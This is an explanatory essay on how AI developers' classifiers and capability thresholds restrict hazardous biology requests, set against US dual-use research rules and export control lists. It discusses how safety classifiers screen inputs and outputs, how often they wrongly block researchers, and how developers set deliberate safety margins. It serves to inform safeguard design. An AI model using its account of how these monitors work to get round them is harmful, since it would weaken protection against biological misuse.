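# How hazardous-biology categories in AI safeguards separate dangerous requests from legitimate science

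## Why dangerous and useful biology overlap

Companies that offer AI chatbots block some questions about biology. A chatbot that explains how a vaccine works may decline to help plan a virology experiment, or the company's software may pass the question to a weaker model, because the same help could be used to build a biological weapon. Often a misuse classifier makes this decision. It is an automated system that assigns a request or an answer to a category and can trigger a block. The categories come from a hazard taxonomy, a written set of rules about which biological content a company prohibits, restricts or allows.

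Every safety framework that a leading AI developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues there that a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target. It also argues that cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies have weakened a barrier that used to protect people without anyone having to maintain it.

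Developers fear uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. The evidence for it is uneven. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those who had only the internet. A laboratory trial in 2024 showed no uplift, though it had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols. By August 2026 Anthropic was more confident, and judged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its new model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious user significant uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk. The blocks are therefore a precaution. They hinder researchers every week, and their benefit is an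 estimate because nobody has observed the attacks they are meant to prevent.

### One body of knowledge, two uses

Dual-use biology is knowledge or work that is useful but could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

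In both cases the medicine depended on the hazardous step, so even a more careful scientist could not have skipped it. AI capabilities overlap in the same way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy, so broadly suppressing that ability could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research.

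Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing hazardous material from its training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, this is hard to do without also damaging the model's knowledge of vaccines and disease. A filter around the model avoids that damage because it leaves the model's knowledge intact and lets the developer decide request by request what to allow. But dangerous and useful biology overlap in requests too, so someone still has to define which requests are dangerous and which are legitimate.

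### What a classifier does and where it sits

The simplest filters look for keywords. More elaborate ones are language models that a developer trains on examples to estimate how likely each piece of text is to contain restricted material. The system acts when that probability exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic's classifiers are of this kind and are smaller than the model they guard.

A classifier can check the request before the model answers, the answer as the model produces it, and any other material the model reads. It can also stop an answer midway. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected applications, so a block can come from content the user never typed. For example, a student who uploads a folder of papers and asks for a summary might trigger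 the classifier with a passage she has not read.

When the classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it outright or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for flagged biology requests on Fable 5 and tells the user about the switch.

Other safeguards work alongside the classifier and are easy to confuse with it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate monitors that block unsafe responses, and suspending accounts for misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what customers may not do, explicitly states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Researchers who test these systems need the same caution. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested language models as screeners of biological sequences, treats a refusal as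 a policy response that correlates with hazard, not as a finding that the sequence is hazardous.

### Why "virology" cannot settle the matter

A question about viruses might come from a school pupil who wants to know how a virus enters a cell, a pharmacist checking an antiviral drug, a vaccine team whose culture keeps failing, or someone who wants to make a pathogen spread more easily. Because all four requests are virology, a filter that works by subject has to block all of them or none.

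*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a general-purpose safety classifier, argues that a taxonomy labels data but does not specify a decision boundary, because each topic includes both harmful and legitimate uses. Its developers therefore start with a classifier constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language from which the classifier's training examples are made, that describes both the behaviour to block and the contexts to preserve. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) contrasts detailed constitutions with broad principles such as "don't help make weapons", which leave borderline cases open. Its constitution for harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. Neither paper is specifically about biology, but Anthropic builds its biology classifier in a similar way, with a constitution that describes benign uses in detail.

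What goes into the rules, if subject will not do? Published policies draw on several features of a request, and each one fails somewhere.

The agent, meaning the organism or toxin involved, is the easiest part of a request to check. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring for terms related to dangerous pathogens and toxins as a standard measure. But pathogen names appear far more often in vaccine papers, outbreak news and history lessons than in plans for weapons.

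What someone is doing is a better sign of danger than the field they work in. Anthropic bans designing, producing and acquiring biological weapons, and also bans work on biological agents that aims to adjust properties such as lethality or transmissibility. These rules restrict activities and don't forbid any branch of biology, and the policy does not categorically exclude any industry.

Another factor is how actionable the detail is, meaning how directly a reader could carry it out. OpenAI relies heavily on this factor. For dual-use requests from the general public, in fields such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, it trains its models to offer high-level insight and to withhold the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. The models can therefore treat two questions about the same organism and experiment differently. The drawback is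 that working scientists already have the high-level insight and need help with the troubleshooting.

A user's stated purpose is probably the weakest feature for separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Malicious users do not always announce their intentions, and Anthropic argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that those who do are often not very sophisticated. Even an honest answer can mislead. The Soviet Biopreparat programme, which aimed to produce biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work and would have said so in good faith if asked.

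If the text of a request does not reveal intent, a developer can look at who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one input to its safeguards, and points life-science organisations to a verification programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the clearest case, a single model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has the stricter biology safeguards. Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations, so a vetted user can get an answer to a question that Fable blocks. Its successor is also restricted to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

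Some safeguards still block requests partly by subject. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 to expect blocks on a large fraction of dual-use queries in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and calls its blocks "intentionally broad". Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, and classroom biology, should mostly get through. Subject here is a rough proxy, used where the developer does not yet trust its classifier to distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate ones. As a result, the filter can repeatedly block a drug designer who fully complies with the Usage Policy.

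### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a request outside the restricted category, and a false negative when it fails to block one inside it. The table shows both errors for an invented case in which a classifier checks 10,000 biology requests, 100 of which belong to the restricted category.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
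| Inside the restricted category | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Outside the restricted category | 210 (false positives) | 9,690 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of restricted content that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged content that is restricted, here 90 out of 300, or 30%.

So seven in ten blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly stops only about 2% of the requests outside the category (210 of 9,900). This happens because restricted requests are rare. If only 10 in 10,000 requests were restricted, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 9 and wrongly block about 212, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. A developer who reports a low false positive rate and a biologist who complains that nearly every block is a mistake may both be right about the same system.

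Every number in the table also depends on where the developer set the category's boundary. If 60 of the 90 correct blocks stopped requests from vaccine researchers, because the developer had decided to restrict their kind of work, all 60 would still count as successes in the table.

### Errors and deliberate restrictions

Legitimate work can thus end in a block for two unrelated reasons, and complaints about "overblocking" often run them together.

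Some false positives are plain errors, where the system misreads benign content. *Clio* (2024), a paper on an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations for analysis, reports that the company's safety classifiers had flagged requests for résumé advice and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In the *BioFirewall* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rejected a harmless biological sequence because it judged some letters invalid, though they were standard symbols for an ambiguous position.

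The other reason is deliberate restriction. Some useful work falls inside the category as the developer defined it, so the classifier is correct to flag the request and works as intended. Anthropic states that Fable 5 will continue to block dual-use queries from professional biology and drug development. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its standard safeguards, and concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that they can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. A team starting from snake venom today, as the developers of captopril did, would presumably run into this kind of block.

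Clearer rules and better training examples reduce errors, but they don't help the venom team, who need the developer either to redraw the category or to verify who they are and let them through. Anthropic reached much the same view after examining two research projects on molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Its classifier had allowed most of that work by design, because the restricted category was narrower. The company concluded that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from such specialised work, so a classifier alone will either block some legitimate work or allow some harmful work. It therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The argument is persuasive for specialised work of this kind, but it has little bearing on the school pupil or the pharmacist, whose questions a better classifier could learn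 to recognise.

Blocks within a safety margin fit neither description neatly. The margin consists of content that is very probably benign but that a developer blocks on purpose because it is close to restricted content. Anthropic still counts these blocks as false positives. The later *System Card* defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", in a passage on cybersecurity that also announces a wider safety margin and the continued blocking of some benign uses out of caution. That definition is hard to reconcile with the margin, since a developer who sets a margin intends the blocks inside it. A fall in published false positives could mean that the classifier has become better at identifying restricted biology or that the developer has accepted a thinner margin. Neither change would allow the dual-use research that the category restricts on purpose.

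## Categories inherited from research oversight and export control

Governments had to separate dangerous biology from useful biology long before AI developers did. Some of their rules name organisms and toxins, while others describe types of experiments or their likely results. AI policies often use similar categories. For instance, Anthropic's ban on adjusting a biological agent's lethality or transmissibility closely resembles two categories in US research policy. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) found no standard guidelines on what counts as a biological risk in assessments of AI models, and suggested research oversight frameworks and export control lists as a possible starting point.

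### Lists of named agents

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* covers pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health, or to animal and plant products. Any organisation in the United States that possesses, uses or transfers one of them must register with the programme. This requirement applies regardless of who funds the work, whereas most US research oversight, as Batalis points out, covers only federally funded projects.

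Even here, an agent's name alone doesn't determine whether the rules apply. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the rules do not cover an agent in its natural environment that nobody has cultivated or collected, organisms that are no longer viable, a toxin found in an original food or clinical sample, or toxin stocks below set amounts. A laboratory can also apply to exclude an attenuated (weakened) strain of a pathogen. It has to submit evidence, such as a documented history of not causing disease and data showing that the strain rarely regains its virulence. The full rules apply even to a harmless strain until the programme agrees to exclude it, and they apply again if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

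The Australia Group is a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. Its members apply the agreed measures through national licensing, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. One of its lists, the *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), has 57 entries for viruses and 22 for bacteria, along with fungi, toxins and genetic material. An entry covers isolated live cultures, extracted toxins and deliberately contaminated material, whether the agent is natural, modified or synthesised from scratch.

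The list exempts vaccines that have a licence or authorisation for a clinical trial, and authorised medical products made from certain toxins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), which runs the US export rules, clarified them to match the vaccine exemption. These exemptions cover products in or near clinical use, so they don't help a vaccine team still working with a live pathogen in the lab. But listed items can still be exported under licence. The Australia Group says licensing lets legitimate trade proceed because it lowers the risk that a company unwittingly supplies a weapons programme.

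Lists cover some things too broadly. The Australia Group's warning list includes one bacterium because past weapons programmes acquired it, although the group recognises that the bacterium is ubiquitous.

Lists also miss some hazards. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) argues that risk comes from what an agent can do, not from its identity. A virus assembled from several related strains may not clearly match any entry on a list. Lists can also be too broad when most strains of a species are harmless and a few are not, and US officials have had to rewrite their rules for one such species. The Australia Group has partly addressed these problems by adding a test of function. A gene from a listed bacterium or fungus is covered only if it is a significant hazard or could make an organism more able to cause disease. For listed viruses, any gene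 specific to the virus is covered.

Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, called pathogen lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, quote that judgement and apply it to AI. They accept that lists draw clear lines that are easy to follow, and that lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. For testing AI models, they prefer to assess capabilities, such as whether a model helps someone make a pathogen more transmissible, whatever the pathogen is. That seems right for a chatbot, since it supplies information and not organisms.

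### Kinds of experiment and expected results

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, and sorted the research they covered into two categories.

Category 1, dual-use research of concern, covers only projects that meet three conditions. The project must involve an agent from a list that includes the Select Agents and other high-risk pathogens. Scientists must reasonably anticipate that it will produce one of nine outcomes, among them greater transmissibility, greater virulence and resistance to treatment. The institution or the funding agency must also judge that someone could misapply the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

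Category 2 covers pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and depends on the expected result of the research, not on a list of starting organisms. The policy defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease. Research falls into Category 2 if it is likely to enhance such a pathogen, or to turn another pathogen into one, so that the resulting pathogen may significantly threaten public health or national security. Recreating or using an eradicated pathogen of this kind also counts, but a virus circulating in nature is not an "enhanced" pathogen, however dangerous it is.

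Both categories depend on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the policy applies to outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts need not be confident of the outcome, but one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Without that exclusion, almost any experiment on a pathogen might qualify, because pathogens can mutate whenever scientists grow them.

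The 2024 policy also describes work that typically falls outside Category 2:

- surveillance, including collecting samples, sequencing and basic characterisation, as long as nobody modifies the pathogen to make it more transmissible or virulent in humans
- evaluating, testing and producing vaccines
- evaluating and developing antivirals for human viruses already in circulation

These are presumptions, and researchers still have to watch for unexpected results. They apply only to Category 2, so vaccine work on a listed agent could still fall into Category 1. In an emergency, a department head could waive the oversight process for a named agent for 180 days at a time.

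These categories can be both too broad and too narrow. "Altering" a pathogen's host range, one of the nine outcomes, includes even changes that make a virus less able to infect people, so the later judgement about misuse has to screen those cases out. The popular label "gain of function" is looser still. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, notes that people use it for Category 2 work, although it also covers much research that is not high risk. Category 1 covers only listed agents, and the policy only encourages institutions to look out for others. The policy also leaves oversight of purely computational work voluntary.

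### The US rules in late 2026

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It argued that dangerous gain-of-function research could endanger American lives and that the previous administration had overseen it too weakly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research that protects people from biological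 threats.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), came more than ten months after the deadline. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the science office approved it on 20 July 2026 and the White House released it on 28 July. The policy drops both the agent list and the two categories, and describes this as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach.

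Under the new policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund it. If a project has only the potential to produce such an outcome, an agency may fund it after an independent review body has checked that the project does not meet the full definition. Separate rules restrict federally funded research abroad.

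The table compares the outcomes that each set of rules covers, under the policies' own general headings.

| Expected outcome | 2024 policy, Category 1 (listed agents) | 2024 policy, Category 2 (pandemic potential) | 2026 policy (any harmful biological agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater transmissibility | Yes | Yes, in humans | Yes |
| Greater virulence or harm | Yes | Yes, in humans | Yes |
| Greater toxicity, or a novel toxin | Yes | Not listed | Not listed separately |
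| Greater stability or ease of dissemination | Yes | If it helps spread between humans | Yes |
| Altered host range or tropism (the tissues an agent infects) | Yes | If it helps spread between humans | Yes |
| Harder to detect | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Resistance to prevention or treatment | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Disrupted immunity | Yes | Yes, in humans | Yes |
| A more susceptible host population | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
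| An eradicated or extinct agent | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The outcomes have changed little, but the policy covers many more organisms. It now defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food or materials. The policy's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", which can mean damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, calls the result a "single, clear standard". Its clarity is doubtful, because two careful reviewers could easily disagree about how much harm to a crop market is significant.

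The exemptions have become vaguer too. The summary says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but the 2026 policy has no counterpart to the 2024 descriptions of surveillance, vaccine and antiviral work. A footnote instructs reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, so a vaccine team can argue for its project but cannot rely on an exemption. Computational research has firmer protection. The policy does not prohibit it, even when researchers design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but the rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent.

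As of early December 2026, the new policy has formally replaced the old one, but agencies and institutions still have to build much of what it requires. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to send guidance to research institutions. Each agency must issue its own implementation guidance by 16 January 2027. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) reported that the agency, the largest US funder of medical research, was working with other agencies on implementation. The suspension from 2025 continues until the guidance and the review mechanisms exist, so a federally funded laboratory with a "potential" gain-of-function project is probably still waiting. The Select Agent regulations and US export controls remain unchanged.

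### Screening 52,000 preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used software to apply these categories to 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They used only titles, abstracts and other basic details.

A keyword filter first searched for agent names, technical terms and policy terms from the 2024 US policy and the Australia Group list, and kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern and three covered enhanced pandemic pathogens. The researchers devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to capture sensitive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers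 flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23%. Of these, 114 passed the threshold on dual-use research of concern, 142 on enhanced pandemic pathogens and 53 on the governance criteria, with some overlap. The 23% rate applies only to papers that a filter had already selected for dangerous-sounding words. If the same rate held for the other 1,361 papers that the filter kept, the total would be roughly 550, or about 1% of all the preprints.

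Sharma and colleagues report that abstracts often exceed the risk thresholds even when a study has a legitimate public-health aim. They don't count such studies separately, so the paper doesn't show how often this happens. They stress that they are not calling the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent. The study is useful for measuring how much open science touches on the policy headings, but it is a weak measure of hazard for several reasons.

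The study's scoring is looser than the 2024 policy it draws on. Under the policy, research falls into a category only if it meets every condition on the kind of agent, the kind of outcome and the seriousness of the risk. In the study, a high score on one criterion is enough. One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people, which is also true of much surveillance and vaccine work. A score of 3 means there is clear contextual evidence, or partial direct evidence, that a topic is present, not that the research is moderately dangerous. The choice of experimental model can count as contextual evidence.

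The scores also depend heavily on the model. On the filtered papers, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 1.16 across all criteria, while gpt-oss-120b's averaged 0.19. The researchers also measured how well GPT-4.1 agreed with itself across the three runs, using a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative findings, and none reached 0.80, the minimum for reliable conclusions. Several criteria have different names in the reliability results and in the definitions, so it is hard to tell which ones performed well. The scores were not random, though, because papers that the keyword filter had excluded scored close to zero, as did papers from a server that mostly hosts other sciences.

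Scoring papers from their titles and abstracts causes errors in both directions. Titles and abstracts omit the methods and supplementary files, which usually contain the most sensitive details, so a sensitive paper with a bland abstract can be missed. They also tend to emphasize why a pathogen matters, and a sentence about pandemic risk may raise the score of a paper that contains nothing useful to an attacker. No human experts checked the scores at scale, so the size of either error is unknown.

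### From whole projects to single questions

A chatbot's classifier often has even less information than an abstract provides. It receives a message, perhaps with some of the surrounding conversation, and must classify it almost immediately. Under the 2026 policy, by contrast, a scientist with a doubtful project has to name the key people and institutions involved and attest in writing to what the research is. A committee of at least five people with relevant expertise then assesses its risks and benefits, and the independent review body gets about 90 days to make a recommendation.

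Some of the policies' central terms lose their meaning in that setting. Experts can say what they reasonably anticipate from an experiment, but a question about transmissibility has no expected result and may not concern an experiment. The exemptions are just as hard to apply there, because they depend on facts that a message rarely proves, such as whether officials have excluded a strain or a regulator has authorised a trial. Batalis similarly argues of AI safeguards in general that biological risk depends on context and that there is no clear border between risky and harmless pathogens.

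A match also has different consequences in an AI safeguard, and this probably matters most for legitimate researchers. Under the 2024 policy, a project that fell into Category 1 needed an assessment and a plan to reduce its risks, after which the funding agency could approve it. The government could use broad headings because a match led to a closer review. When a classifier uses the same heading to trigger a refusal or a fallback, it restricts the researcher without that review. The 2026 policy contains an outright ban, but it sends doubtful cases to people who can ask for more information and require changes to the experiment.

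For this reason, Pannu and colleagues want AI evaluations to borrow selectively. They recommend starting with the Category 2 outcomes, because a pathogen that spreads can cause far more harm than a toxin or a disease that does not.

However, copying only those headings would leave a gap. The research policies deal mainly with professional scientists who might make a pathogen more dangerous. AI developers also worry about a novice who wants to obtain or produce a dangerous agent that already exists. Laws on possession and export address that problem by controlling the material, but an AI developer can control only the conversation.

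## Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

Before AI developers restrict any biology questions, they have to decide whether a model is capable enough to need the restrictions. They explain how they decide in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the gravest risks from their models. A framework defines a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The developer tests a new model and asks experts to judge how much it could help an attacker. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add the safeguards before releasing it publicly.

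A capability threshold determines whether a model needs safeguards, but it does not identify which of the model's conversations are dangerous. That requires a hazard taxonomy, with rules for classifying content. The frameworks give little detail about these rules and mostly list types of protection, such as classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring.

### The current wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable "an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected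 to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

This wording dates from April 2025 and is still in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, repeats it as Tiers 2 and 3 of its scale. In 2026, OpenAI also used the High and Critical levels when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

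Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, also has two thresholds for these weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 replaces an earlier threshold, CBRN-3, whose name also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

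A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes using the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. CB-2's predecessor, from March 2025, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic last reworded CB-2 in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind, and a month later had to apply the new wording to a model close to the threshold.

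Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, a model reaches the "CBRN uplift level 1" threshold (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to expected harm "at severe scale". The current version, from April 2026, introduced a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk at both levels. At the higher level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

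| Threshold | Who is helped | Kind of threat | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel, or regulated if the model works alone | The same minimum, though OpenAI has millions of deaths in mind |
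| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Known | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced, trained team | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not specified | "Significant but not severe" |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not specified | "Severe", with no figure |

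OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds match closely for novices and known weapons, but less closely for experts. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold only if it can substitute for a world-class specialist. To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, it only has to enable an expert to develop something new and highly dangerous, so a model could arguably reach Critical without reaching CB-2.

Google classifies attackers by resources, not skill, so its threshold could cover a trained biologist with little money as well as a novice. The threshold also depends on reference scenarios that the framework doesn't describe. In a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

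All three companies measure uplift against the past. OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. This keeps the thresholds from drifting upwards. If developers compared each new model with last year's chatbots, every model might seem to add very little, even as the total help available to an attacker grew. At a later stage, when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected.

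### From a threshold to restricted content

A threshold based on novices and known weapons suggests a fairly narrow restricted category. Novices lack practical knowledge that is common among trained biologists, and a public chatbot could make it available to everyone. The obvious content to restrict is guidance that would let an untrained person turn a general idea into a working weapon. OpenAI's limits on practical detail for the general public fit this concern. Most advanced research can stay outside the category because a novice could do little with it.

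A threshold based on how much a model helps experts brings professional research into scope. A team of PhDs already knows the standard techniques, so it needs help with creating original designs, interpreting unfamiliar data and choosing which approach to pursue. A company developing a vaccine needs the same help. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this wider scope by extending its existing protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases" if a model reaches CB-2.

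Anthropic widened its restrictions before any model had reached CB-2. Anthropic concluded in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the underlying model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. But it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

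The strongest evidence that the model was close to CB-2 came from a benign crop-protection exercise. Two of the three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. The model seemed to make up for missing expertise, which would be useful in agricultural research but worried Anthropic. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5, the public version, with additional classifiers that restrict frontier biology research.

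Mythos 5.1 received the same determination in September, and its public version kept the same biology restrictions. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5, another public model, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, yet Opus 5 has narrower restrictions. A drug designer therefore can't predict from a model's threshold status alone whether it will answer her questions.

### How grave the harm should be

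As restrictions widen, it matters more which harms they are meant to prevent. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue for concentrating on the largest harms. They want developers to test whether a model would substantially simplify, speed up or enable work that could cause a new human pandemic, a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. The researchers, most of whom work at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea further in a 2025 paper on dual-use capabilities.

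Their main reason is that such events may be impossible to stop once they begin and could affect the whole world. They also argue that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, so a test aimed at the few dangerous capabilities is less likely to hold back other research. They find the common question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" too vague. They also find it too narrow, because a pandemic could start with a laboratory accident, so they would assess the danger regardless of anyone's intent.

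Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said in 2025 that the company was targeting only the gravest misuse. The 2026 restrictions can be consistent with that position, even though they look like a retreat from it, because CB-2 still concerns events on the scale of COVID-19. But a more capable model could contribute to such an event in more ways, including through work that resembles ordinary research. Focusing on the gravest harms therefore limits the purpose of the restrictions more than the amount of biology they cover.

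Pannu and colleagues propose which capabilities to test, so a developer would have to adapt their proposal to decide which content to block. The developer would then have good reason not to block much toxicology and drug design that has no bearing on transmissible disease. But the proposal would also give low priority to attacks with agents that don't spread. A toxin that killed several thousand people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition but would not cause a pandemic.

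Recent frameworks have also begun to cover smaller harms. Google's tracked level does this, as does OpenAI's legal framework, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These lower figures haven't changed OpenAI's biological thresholds, but they make it harder for a developer to argue that only pandemics matter.

### When developers cannot rule uplift out

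Developers rarely know for certain that a model has crossed a threshold. A test shows what the model did on one occasion, and a determined user may later draw out more capability. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had, "even in the absence of direct evidence". Anthropic does much the same with its CB-1 threshold, applying the safeguards even though it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models reach it.

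The argument for this caution is that a company can lift an unnecessary block within days, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading. If a company waits for proof of the danger before adding safeguards, that proof might not come until there is an attack.

The objection is that "we cannot rule it out" will be true of almost every strong model from now on, so the threshold will stop distinguishing between models and researchers will face restrictions that nobody has shown to be necessary. Both arguments have merit, but they mainly address whether a model should have safeguards, not how much biology those safeguards should cover. A developer can be cautious about a model's abilities and still restrict only a narrow category of requests.

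Anthropic was less cautious in applying the CB-2 label. A strict "cannot rule it out" rule might well have put Mythos 5 over the threshold, since the company thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests from this case that companies make many decisions in a grey area below their official thresholds. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. These levels could clarify why a company has restricted a field of research, but they would have to stay fairly general because a detailed public list of bottlenecks could also help an attacker.

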